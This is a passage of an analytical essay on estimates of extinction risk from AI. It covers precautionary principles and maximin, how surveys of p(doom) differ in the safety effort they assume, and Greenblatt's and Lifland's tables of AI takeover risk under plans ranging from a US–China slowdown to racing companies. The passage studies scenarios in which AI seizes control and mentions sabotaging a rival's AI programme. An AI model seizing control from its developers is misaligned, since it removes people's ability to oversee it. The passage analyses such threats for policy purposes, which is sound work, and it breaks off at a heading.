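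A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay replied that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposals might fail that test. They favour promoting competition, including through openly released models, but acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. A halt to AI development has the opposite problem, because it gives up the benefits of AI even if the danger is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that a policy be useful at negligible risk therefore rules out a halt but not openly released models. Another commenter on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that preparing for one future often makes things worse in another, so any ranking of policies reflects a view about which futures are likely.

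Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase the danger, but this claim is itself a forecast. They argue that if only a few companies had powerful models, a leak or a failed safety technique would do more damage, and fewer researchers could study the systems. Part of their evidence is an analogy with the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread because so many people used Windows. Sceptics could ask whether those worms are a good reference class for superintelligence.

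Sometimes a government needs only a rough range for the risk. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagines a rule that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they cannot say where in that range the benefits will fall. The saturation argument likewise requires only a lower limit on the risk. But if a policy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 20%, a range of 5% to 50% is too wide to determine whether to adopt it.

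### Precautionary principles and maximin

*Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. A popular response is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before there is proof it will happen.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. The weak version, from the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong version, which scientists, lawyers and campaigners drew up at the 1998 Wingspread conference, says that people *should* take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment,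 and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof.

Some writers keep the strong requirements but apply them to fewer dangers. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb et al., 2014) reserves the principle for harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. It would require anyone proposing an action with a suspected risk of this kind to show that the action is almost certainly safe. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, partly because people underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes and politicians put off measures that bring benefits only much later.

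Under *maximin*, a more exact rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This can be absurdly cautious. Sunstein gives the example of a technology that might bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Following maximin would mean banning it to avoid the small loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face a realistic threat of an unacceptable outcome.

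| Rule | What it recommends | What people must know about the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weak principle (Rio) | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures | That the threat is real, and roughly whether the measures are worth their cost |
| Strong principle (Wingspread) | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on those proposing the activity | That the activity raises a threat |
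| Taleb and colleagues | Avoid the action unless it is almost certainly safe | That there is a suspected risk of ruin |
| Sunstein's catastrophic-harm principle | Take special precautions against the worst case | That catastrophe is possible |
| Maximin | Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome | Only which outcomes are possible |
| Gardiner's version of maximin | Use maximin if his conditions hold | That the threat is realistic and its probability is unreliable |

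Most of these rules therefore treat 5% and 50% alike. If extinction is a realistic threat at both probabilities, someone who estimates 5% has the same reason for precaution as someone who estimates 50%.

People still need some idea of the probability to decide which threats are realistic. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises this problem for proposals to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. These proposals call for precaution once the probability of sentience passes some threshold, but nobody can apply that rule confidently without knowing which side of the threshold a system is on. For extinction, the difficulty is greatest near the threshold for a realistic threat. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million may deny that the threat is realistic, while people who put it at 5% or 50% would probably both accept that it is.

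Gardiner's condition about gains is harder to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and that regulators should consider possible "miracles" too. Elsewhere, in *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy". Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable if the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to wait for more information.

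Maximin also has surprising implications for safety measures that might fail. Suppose extinction is as bad as losing 100 units of value, and running a safety programme is as bad as losing 5. Either AI is safe without the programme, AI is dangerous but the programme works, or AI is dangerous and the programme fails.

| Option | AI is safe anyway | Programme would work | Programme would fail | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
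|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 | 95 |
| Programme | −5 | −5 | −105 | −105 | 5 |

Maximin rejects the programme because the worst outcome is to pay for it and go extinct anyway. Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. Skipping a programme that would have worked loses 95 more than necessary, while paying for a useless one loses only 5 more, so minimax regret recommends the programme. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar conflict over a dying lake, where a treatment might save the lake but might also harm animals without saving it. Maximin can therefore support a halt that would reliably prevent extinction, but not work that only makes extinction less likely. The weak principle can support such work if it is cost-effective.

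### One pause judged against three baselines

The result of a precautionary argument also depends on what counts as the normal course of events. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said that companies should not scale AI up further until they understood whether they could control it. A government could propose a pause of this kind that lets companies keep using their present systems but bars them from training more powerful ones.

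If the baseline is a world in which nobody builds more powerful AI, then training it is the risky new activity. Under the strong principle, the companies have to show that the training is safe, and the government should adopt the pause. The standard that Taleb and colleagues set would also make the pause hard to end, because lifting it would require near-certainty about safety, so in practice it could become indefinite. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, offers a more flexible reason for waiting. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. After a pause, people could still build superintelligence in ten years, whereas extinction would be permanent.

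If other countries will keep racing to build more powerful AI, a pause in one country could increase the danger by letting less careful developers take the lead. If a rival's system would be one and a half times as likely to cause extinction, handing that rival the lead would raise a 4% risk to 6%, or a 40% risk to 60%. In either case, precaution would favour testing, monitoring and research on control while the race continues. But if the rivals would join the pause, a continuing race is the wrong baseline. The economist Tyler Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation in 2023, whereas Scott Alexander now considers a pause between the United States and China realistic, so the two could disagree about a pause even if they agreed about the technology.

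If the baseline is continued death from disease and ageing, the pause looks dangerous. About 62 million people die every year at the rate Bostrom uses. If more powerful AI could have prevented a tenth of those deaths, about 6 million people would die unnecessarily in each year of delay. People can invoke precaution in favour of building AI on these grounds, much as Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. But the cures are uncertain too, and someone who demands strong evidence of the danger should also demand it of the benefits. The version of precaution that guards against irreversible ruin also wouldn't support building, since humanity survives even though individuals die.

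At the same probability of extinction, a pause in AI development can count as a precaution or fail to. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may sincerely call their policies cautious, though one wants to stop development and the other wants to continue it.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein thinks conflicts like this one are fatal to the strong principle. In *Paralyzing Principle* he argues that because every option carries risk, a universal rule of precaution forbids "every imaginable step, including no step at all". The pause could let a reckless rival take the lead, and rejecting the pause could let a careless company cause extinction. According to Sunstein (2003), the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook the wider effects of regulation. Someone who considers only the danger of AI will think precaution requires a pause, while someone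 who considers only the deaths during the pause will think it forbids one.

Defenders reply that Sunstein is attacking a rule that few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most versions apply only to severe harm, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Limiting the principle to catastrophes strengthens this reply. If pausing AI development would only make people poorer for a few years, while continuing could cause extinction, a rule against risking extinction forbids continuing but not pausing.

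The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a test for harder cases. The rule that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it, and governments should choose the least burdensome precaution that passes this test. Suppose the rule is to avoid any action with a credible chance of causing extinction. If a pause in AI development might lead a rival to build AI recklessly, the rule could forbid the pause as well as recommend it. Steel would have regulators demand stronger evidence of a threat until the rule no longer forbids the precaution it recommends. They might find, for example, that there is enough evidence that we could lose control of AI, but not that a pause would lead a rival to build it recklessly.

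This answers the charge of paralysis well, but it brings back some of the comparison that precaution was supposed to avoid. If both options carry a credible threat of extinction, people have to judge which threat is more likely or has better evidence. If a pause carried a 10% risk of extinction, it would be a bad choice for someone who puts the risk from building AI at 5% and a good one for someone who puts it at 50%. These two people can support the same precaution only when the danger on one side is clearly worse or clearly better supported by evidence.

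### Uncertainty and safety

Cowen draws almost the opposite lesson from uncertainty. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, first posted on his blog in March 2023, he points out that nobody foresaw the effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He also thinks that arguing about the future makes people gloomier, because destruction is easier to imagine than the ways a society might adapt. Cowen supports AI safety research and has funded some of it, but concludes that "we should take the plunge".

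In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander uses the term "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that uncertainty would be no reason to relax.

Alexander looks for a better version of Cowen's argument and rejects each one he finds. If Cowen means that new inventions almost never kill everyone, Alexander can answer that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a risk near 100% instead of near zero. If Cowen means that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures, a person could make the starship seem harmless by thinking of more reasons for its visit. A lack of proof also doesn't make the probability zero. Alexander recalls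 that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, before anyone had studied the question, doctors told people there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans.

Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33% when he wrote this, after much thought about the arguments. His claim that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50% is less convincing. It relies on a general rule that treats unknown possibilities as equally likely, which Sunstein calls "essentially arbitrary". The rule has the same flaw that Alexander finds in counting the reasons for the starship's visit. Extinction gets a probability of a half if the alternatives are extinction and survival, but a third if survival under human control and survival under AI control count separately.

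Cowen's essay also contains a better argument, which Alexander does not answer. Cowen thinks Americans have enjoyed unusual safety and slow technological change, and that this period is ending whatever they decide about AI. In his view, they therefore cannot choose "ongoing stasis", and refusing to build AI could leave them facing the upheaval without AI's benefits. This is a reason to compare building AI with a realistic alternative instead of an idealised calm, but it does not show that building AI is safe or that companies should build it quickly.

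Cowen is not entirely agnostic about AI, since he expects its good effects to considerably outweigh the bad. According to a comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, radical uncertainty about safety should reduce optimism as well as pessimism.

Uncertainty favours caution most clearly when surprises are more likely to be bad than good. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who consider a choice between a well-understood option and one that depends on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will overrate the second option. Cowen could reply that the surprises from past technologies were good on balance. People who fear superintelligence could answer that humanity survived the bad surprises from printing and fossil fuels and so had time to respond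 to them.

Cowen later argued that people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom because of an uncertain danger, according to the podcast summary he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects the people who want restrictions to justify them. Taleb and colleagues would instead require anyone whose actions are suspected of risking extinction to show that those actions are safe. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether to build AI even if they agreed that nobody knows the probability of extinction.

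## What published risk estimates assume about safety effort

Journalists and campaigners who quote an extinction probability usually take it from a survey or a well-known researcher, and seldom mention what it assumes about safety effort. *List of p(doom) values*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, puts survey averages next to individual guesses. The people listed define doom differently and make different assumptions about safety effort. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, has a p(doom) of 40% and says that the other 60% is largely "we can pause". If he thinks a pause would certainly work, and the chance of a pause makes up more than half of that 60%, he must put the risk without a pause above 57%.

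### Surveys that leave the baseline open

The most familiar survey figure is a median of 5%, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In autumn 2023 they contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part. Most participants received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

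| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

None of the questions specifies what governments, companies or researchers will do about the danger. Some respondents may have given an overall forecast, while others may have assumed that today's level of effort would continue.

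The answers also depend on wording, regardless of the baseline. The median estimate for extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million after seeing the odds of some unlikely events.

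In a separate question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. That excludes futures in which nobody builds such AI, so the risk should be at least as high as in an overall forecast. But the median estimate for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was again 5%. Most respondents may have already assumed that someone would build it, or 5% may have just been a round number for a small but serious risk.

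The medians for the first and third questions in the table were the same in 2022, when far fewer people answered. The latest published answers are three years old. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, held another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first question. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement doesn't show how much safety effort the estimates assume, because the question didn't specify that for the models either.

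### The same question with a baseline

Kestin and Soares (2026) filled that gap in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a survey of the audience at a Harvard event where Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin raised counterarguments. They asked the first question in the table but told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The answers estimate a no-effort risk in the sense that governments and others hardly restrain the companies, though the companies may still do their own safety work.

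About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. The median answer was 40–60% before the event and 60–80% afterwards, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Kestin and Soares say the added assumption may have raised the answers. But people who choose to attend a talk with that title are probably more worried than most, and the attendees picked from ranges instead of writing in a number. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from the baseline.

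The rise during the event is easier to interpret because the baseline was the same both times. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range and six to a lower one. They either changed their minds about AI or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

### Asking what more effort would achieve

Two surveys of people who work on AI risk come closer to measuring the effect of safety effort. *Existential risk from AI survey results* describes the first, which Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran in 2021. Of about 117 people surveyed, 44 (38%) responded. The survey asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse because of too little technical safety research, and how likely it was to be drastically worse because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second.

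To show how much research he had in mind, he gave the example in his notes of ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before AGI arrives. The first answer is therefore roughly the risk reduction from a research programme of that size, while the second is closer to an overall forecast for one kind of failure.

A respondent's risk forecast can differ widely from their answer to the question about research. One respondent gave a forecast of 30% and answered 25% on research, explaining that a civilisation willing to pause for so much research could remove most of the risk. Another gave a forecast of 50% but answered 20% on research, because the question seemed to exclude work on how companies deploy AI. The second respondent was more pessimistic but expected less from research, though someone who saw only the forecasts would probably guess that this respondent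 expected more from it.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett sent the other survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in 2020, and 75 (56%) replied, according to *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, which included extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The median was 10%. They then asked what the probability would be if nothing else important changed but AI safety received no further work or money from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality, three overlapping movements in which many people worry about AI. The median rose to about 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*.

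This is the closest that any of these surveys comes to a paired question. Taken at face value, the medians mean that the expected work of these movements lowers the risk by 15 percentage points. If respondents thought the work was only 75% likely to happen, doing it would lower the risk by 20 points. But subtracting one median from another gives only a rough guide, because the median respondent may be different for each question.

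The 25% is the estimated risk if only the work of certain people were removed, while companies, governments and other researchers carried on as before. Astral Codex Ten describes it as the risk "if we don't make a directed effort to prevent it", which wrongly makes it sound as if nobody would try.

The overall median was 10% in the 2020 survey and 30% in Bensinger's, even though the 2020 survey covered more kinds of catastrophe, including deliberate misuse. Of the respondents who gave an affiliation, 19% worked at MIRI in Bensinger's survey, compared with 2% in the 2020 survey. The 2020 survey also used multiple choice, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which Bensinger thought might make low answers seem more normal. These two differences alone could explain the gap.

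### Forecasts that allow for a response

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a 10% existential risk from AI over the next hundred years. This estimate allows for the possibility that humanity will respond to growing dangers with substantial efforts to reduce them. If Ord had assumed that concern and resources would stay at present levels, his figures would have been considerably higher and, he thought, misleading.

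Ord estimates the total existential risk at one in six. He puts it at one in three under business as usual, but expects humanity to act in time to halve it. He gives no separate business-as-usual figure for AI. If AI's risk doubled along with the total, it would rise from 10% to 20%.

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis starts from Ord's figures, so its baseline may already include some of the measures it recommends. This barely affects their result, because they estimate the risk reduction separately. But multiplying Ord's 10% by the share of the risk that a new policy would remove could understate the policy's benefit.

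Forecasting tournaments also encourage participants to account for how they expect people to respond to a risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The organisers rewarded accuracy, so participants who expected governments to act had a reason to include that in their forecasts.

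The AI experts estimated a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 12% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, according to PauseAI's list. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Participants had an incentive to persuade each other, but few changed their views, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026 on the risk of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

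These forecasts specify how fast AI progresses but not how much effort goes into safety. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before so many people could die, so their figures already allow for a response. Others may have expected less of a response. The panel's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The published results do not show how much safer the experts think such restrictions would make the world.

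### Shah's 90%

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gave an "extremely rough" guess of a 90% chance that advanced AI will not cause extinction by working against humans, even without any additional intervention from current longtermists. The estimate is unusual because it sounds like a forecast that AI will be safe with no effort at all.

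The remaining 10% is a no-effort risk only in the sense that it excludes extra work by longtermists. Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI would develop gradually, so researchers would notice safety problems and fix them properly. He also expected the institutions developing AI to be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. His baseline therefore includes much safety effort by other people. The 10% estimate leaves out dangers such as deliberate misuse, and he gave it before adjusting for other researchers' opinions.

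As with the 2020 survey, the conditions attached to the number changed as people repeated it. A commenter on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* compared three versions. The interviewer had asked how likely things were to go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". The post reported a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention, with no mention of whose intervention or which dangers. The third version was narrower, referring to intervention by longtermists and to AI working against humans, and Shah said it was the best of the three.

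Shah added that at another time of day, or in slightly different words, he might have said 80% or 95%. That would put the risk between 5% and 20%, a fourfold range from one person using one baseline. He also thought he agreed more with the philosopher Will MacAskill, whose number was quite different, than he would with a random safety researcher who also said 90%.

In December 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Rohin Shah, then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, they discuss why Shah thinks the ordinary safety techniques AI companies use will probably prevent a catastrophe. His judgement assumes that companies make an effort on safety, so it does not show how dangerous he thinks AI would be if they stopped.

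### Human choices behind the number

A critic of the term "p(doom)" argues that giving an unconditional probability treats people as spectators of their own future. Some people the critic has met give a low figure because they think charging ahead would be so obviously dangerous that humanity will surely slow down. A listener may conclude that slowing down is unnecessary, the opposite of what the speaker believes. Predictions can also affect the outcome. If the head of a company says rivals will never slow down, the rivals may take this as a sign that the company won't either.

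One reader thought that many people's p(doom) is really the risk if nobody acts to reduce it. Another replied that the distinction hardly matters, since choosing between the best and worst options open to one person would change the probability by less than 0.01 percentage points. Even if international action could greatly reduce the risk, one person could do little to bring it about. This reply is fair for most private individuals, but a government deciding whether to join an agreement could face very different risks depending on its choice.

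In *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Raymond Arnold proposed separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques from the overall forecast, because he sees how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it as fairly different questions. He thinks a single number that covers both can end up expressing a mood more than a prediction.

The objection that builders will have better techniques by then applies only to survey questions that specify which techniques builders use. A survey could instead specify the level of effort, and ask how large the risk would be if companies used the best methods of the time but nobody spent more on safety than they do today.

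### How much different baselines can explain

The table sorts these estimates by the safety effort they assume.

| Estimate | Safety effort assumed | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | Not stated | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% or 10% |
| Kauk, language models | Not stated | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Bensinger, second question | Not stated | Drastically worse future because AI does not do what was intended | 30% |
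| Ord | The response he expects | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | The response they expect | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2026 panel, experts | The response they expect, given slow or rapid AI progress | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% or 10% |
| 2020 survey, main question | Not stated, but probably the expected effort | Existential catastrophe | 10% |
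| 2020 survey, second condition | No further work from longtermists and allied movements | Existential catastrophe | About 25% |
| Shah | No additional work from longtermists | Extinction by AI working against humans | About 10% |
| Kestin and Soares, Harvard audience | Little outside restraint on companies | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% before the event, 60–80% after |

Estimates that leave out some safety effort tend to be higher, but they also come from different people and count different outcomes. The best evidence therefore comes from people who estimated the risk under two baselines. Ord's total risk doubles under business as usual, and the median in the 2020 survey rises by a factor of 2.5. The odds rise by factors of 2.5 and 3, respectively.

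Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. In log odds, a threefold change in the odds covers a little over a third of that distance. Different assumptions about safety effort could explain more of the gap if one speaker assumed no effort and the other a very successful one, as the example of David showed. But the two cases with actual numbers suggest that a tenfold gap in probability usually has other causes as well.

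Different assumptions about safety effort can't fully explain a gap as wide as the one between Dean Ball's p(doom) of under 0.1% and Max Tegmark's of over 90%. Going from 0.1% to 90% multiplies the odds by about 9,000, and a threefold change covers only an eighth of that distance in log odds. Someone who put the risk at 90% without safety effort would have to be about 99.9% sure that enough effort will happen and succeed to arrive at a forecast of 0.1%. Ball and Tegmark must disagree about AI itself, such as how powerful it will become or how hard it will be to control.

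People who answer the same question also give very different estimates. On Bensinger's question about AI not doing what its deployers intended, the median was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI. In the 2020 survey, individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Differences in knowledge may play a part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But some respondents may also have assumed different baselines, because the questions did not specify one.

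A better survey would ask each person about one outcome and one period, in four parts:

- How likely is human extinction from AI by 2100, all things considered?
- How likely is it if safety effort stays at its present level?
- How likely is it if governments carry out a particular policy, such as a pause with agreed terms?
- How likely are governments to carry out that policy?

The second and third questions should, like the 2020 survey, ask people to imagine changing only the safety effort in the world as it is. The difference between the two answers is then the risk reduction. If people who forecast 5% and 50% give similar answers to these two questions, they, like Anna and Boris, disagree mainly about what governments will do. If their answers to the second question are far apart, they disagree about the danger itself.

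Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, which is close to a question about policy. About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. They did not ask how much each speed would change the risk, so we can't tell from the answers whether respondents who chose slower progress expected it to prevent extinction or only to reduce the risk slightly.

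A simpler experiment would measure the effect of the baseline directly. AI Impacts already gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups, so it could add the Harvard assumption about unimpeded companies to the question for half of its respondents. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance would come from the added words.

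## How far safety effort could lower the risk

Few surveys ask for the risk at more than one level of safety effort. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at five levels, from strong international cooperation to almost no effort. In a takeover, AI systems with goals their developers did not intend seize control from people. Greenblatt also gives the probability of each level of effort, so readers can calculate his overall forecast and how much he expects each increase in effort to lower the risk.

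### Greenblatt's five plans

The plans differ in the political will they need and the lead time they provide for safety work. In Plan A, governments cooperate closely, invest heavily in safety and let AI advance slowly over about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for focused safety work.

In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on safety. It aims to hand further work over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover is "janky". In Plan D, the company's leaders show little interest in safety, and a small internal team does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will for a better plan.

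| Plan | Lead time | Probability of the plan | Takeover risk under it | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| B | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.3 points |
| C | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5 points |
| D | None given | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| E | None given | 15% | 75% | 11.25 points |
| Overall forecast | | | | 38.15% |

Greenblatt's estimate of the probability of takeover is 7%, 38% or 75%, depending on how much safety effort he assumes. It is 68 percentage points lower under the best plan than under the worst. The next table splits that reduction into steps from a worse plan to a better one. For each step, the last column shows how far his overall forecast would fall if the better plan replaced the worse one in every case where the worse one would have happened.

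| Improvement | Risk reduction | Fall in the overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From E to D | 30 points | 4.5 points |
| From D to C | 25 points | 11.25 points |
| From C to B | 7 points | 1.75 points |
| From B to A | 6 points | 0.6 points |

Moving from Plan E to Plan D reduces the risk most, but moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall forecast of risk more because Plan D is three times as likely as Plan E. This fits Greenblatt's conclusion that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies matter a lot.

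Extra time accounts for only part of the difference between the plans. Going from Plan B to Plan A adds about eight years and lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, while going from Plan D to Plan C adds a few months and lowers it by 25. This is presumably because a company whose leaders care about safety also puts far more staff and computing power into safety work. The steps are fairly similar in proportional terms, with each removing between 35% and 56% of the remaining risk.

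One critic doubted the 13% estimate for Plan B because the United States can spend one to three years on safety only if China does not catch up. Greenblatt replied briefly that the US might sabotage Chinese AI companies. The critic asked the AI model Claude to reconsider the figure and got about 27%, with a range from 15% to 45%. If Greenblatt accepted 27% and changed nothing else, his overall forecast would rise by only 1.4 points, but Plan B would go from 7 points safer than Plan C to 7 points more dangerous. The critic thought the same problem would also raise the risk under Plans C and D, which might restore the original order.

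Governments might also agree to Plan A mainly in worlds that were already safer. Some of the 68 points could then come from differences between the worlds rather than between the plans, as with the invented pause that had no effect.

A takeover also might not lead to extinction. An AI system that cared even slightly about people might leave them the Earth, since it would give up very little by doing so. Deriving extinction risks from Greenblatt's estimates therefore requires an assumption about the share of takeovers that lead to extinction. If that share were half under every plan, the extinction risk would range from 3.5% to 37.5%, and each reduction in the table would be half as large. The share might also differ between plans, because a hurried project could produce an AI with worse goals than a careful project would.

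### AI 2040

In July 2026, Greenblatt and five co-authors published *AI 2040*, a much more detailed comparison of plans from the AI Futures Project, the US nonprofit behind *AI 2027*. They stress that the scenario is a recommendation for what governments should do, not a prediction.

In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. Each country declares its AI chips and lets the other's inspectors into its data centres, and all new training stops while they set up better verification. Research restarts in 2030, but almost all of it is public, so rival companies and outside auditors can look for dangerous mistakes. When AI matches top human experts in every field in 2035, developers stop making it more capable and concentrate on making it trustworthy. They resume work towards superintelligence in 2040. Without the deal, AI would have taken over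 all AI research in 2030.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, estimated the results of this plan and its alternatives in a supplement, which Hamamoto (2026) summarises in *What Is AI 2040?* The takeover risks below are 100% minus Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding a takeover. The last column gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assign to each plan.

| Plan | What happens | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Probability of the plan |
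|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

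The supplement does not give comparable figures for a Plan S, in which governments halt frontier development indefinitely.

Lifland assumes that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. This shared starting date makes comparing the plans fairer than comparing worlds that may differ in many other ways. His plans have the same letters as Greenblatt's older ones but are not identical. For instance, Greenblatt's Plan A gives developers ten years, while in Lifland's it takes about six years to get from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over.

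In Greenblatt's estimates, getting the leading company to take safety seriously accounts for 25 of the 38 points of risk reduction between Plan D and Plan A. In Lifland's, that step accounts for only 15 of 47 points, while the step from Plan B to Plan A accounts for 22. Someone who trusts Greenblatt's numbers therefore has good reason to work inside an AI company, while someone who trusts Lifland's has more reason to work towards a treaty.

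How hard each plan is to bring about also matters. Shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall forecast by 0.38 points on Greenblatt's figures and 0.47 on Lifland's. Shifting it to Plan C instead lowers the forecast by 0.25 and 0.15 points, respectively. To achieve the same reduction, a campaign for Plan C therefore has to shift about one and a half times as much probability as a campaign for Plan A on Greenblatt's figures, and about three times as much on Lifland's.

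This trade-off underlies a recent argument among people who fear AI. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander sorts the plans into a global pause and "burning the lead", in which careful companies use whatever lead they have to work on safety with very advanced AI. He wants people to work as hard as they can for a pause but prepare the other plan as a backup. He objects to demands that careful companies stop on their own and warn the public, because doing so could ruin the backup while making a pause only a tiny bit more likely.

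*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) replies that the backup amounts to accelerating so that the good side gets there first, which is the same justification that people who want to race give. If that is right, a company could sincerely intend to follow Plan C but end up in Plan D, and the expected reduction in risk from Plan D to Plan C would not happen.

### Disagreement among the authors

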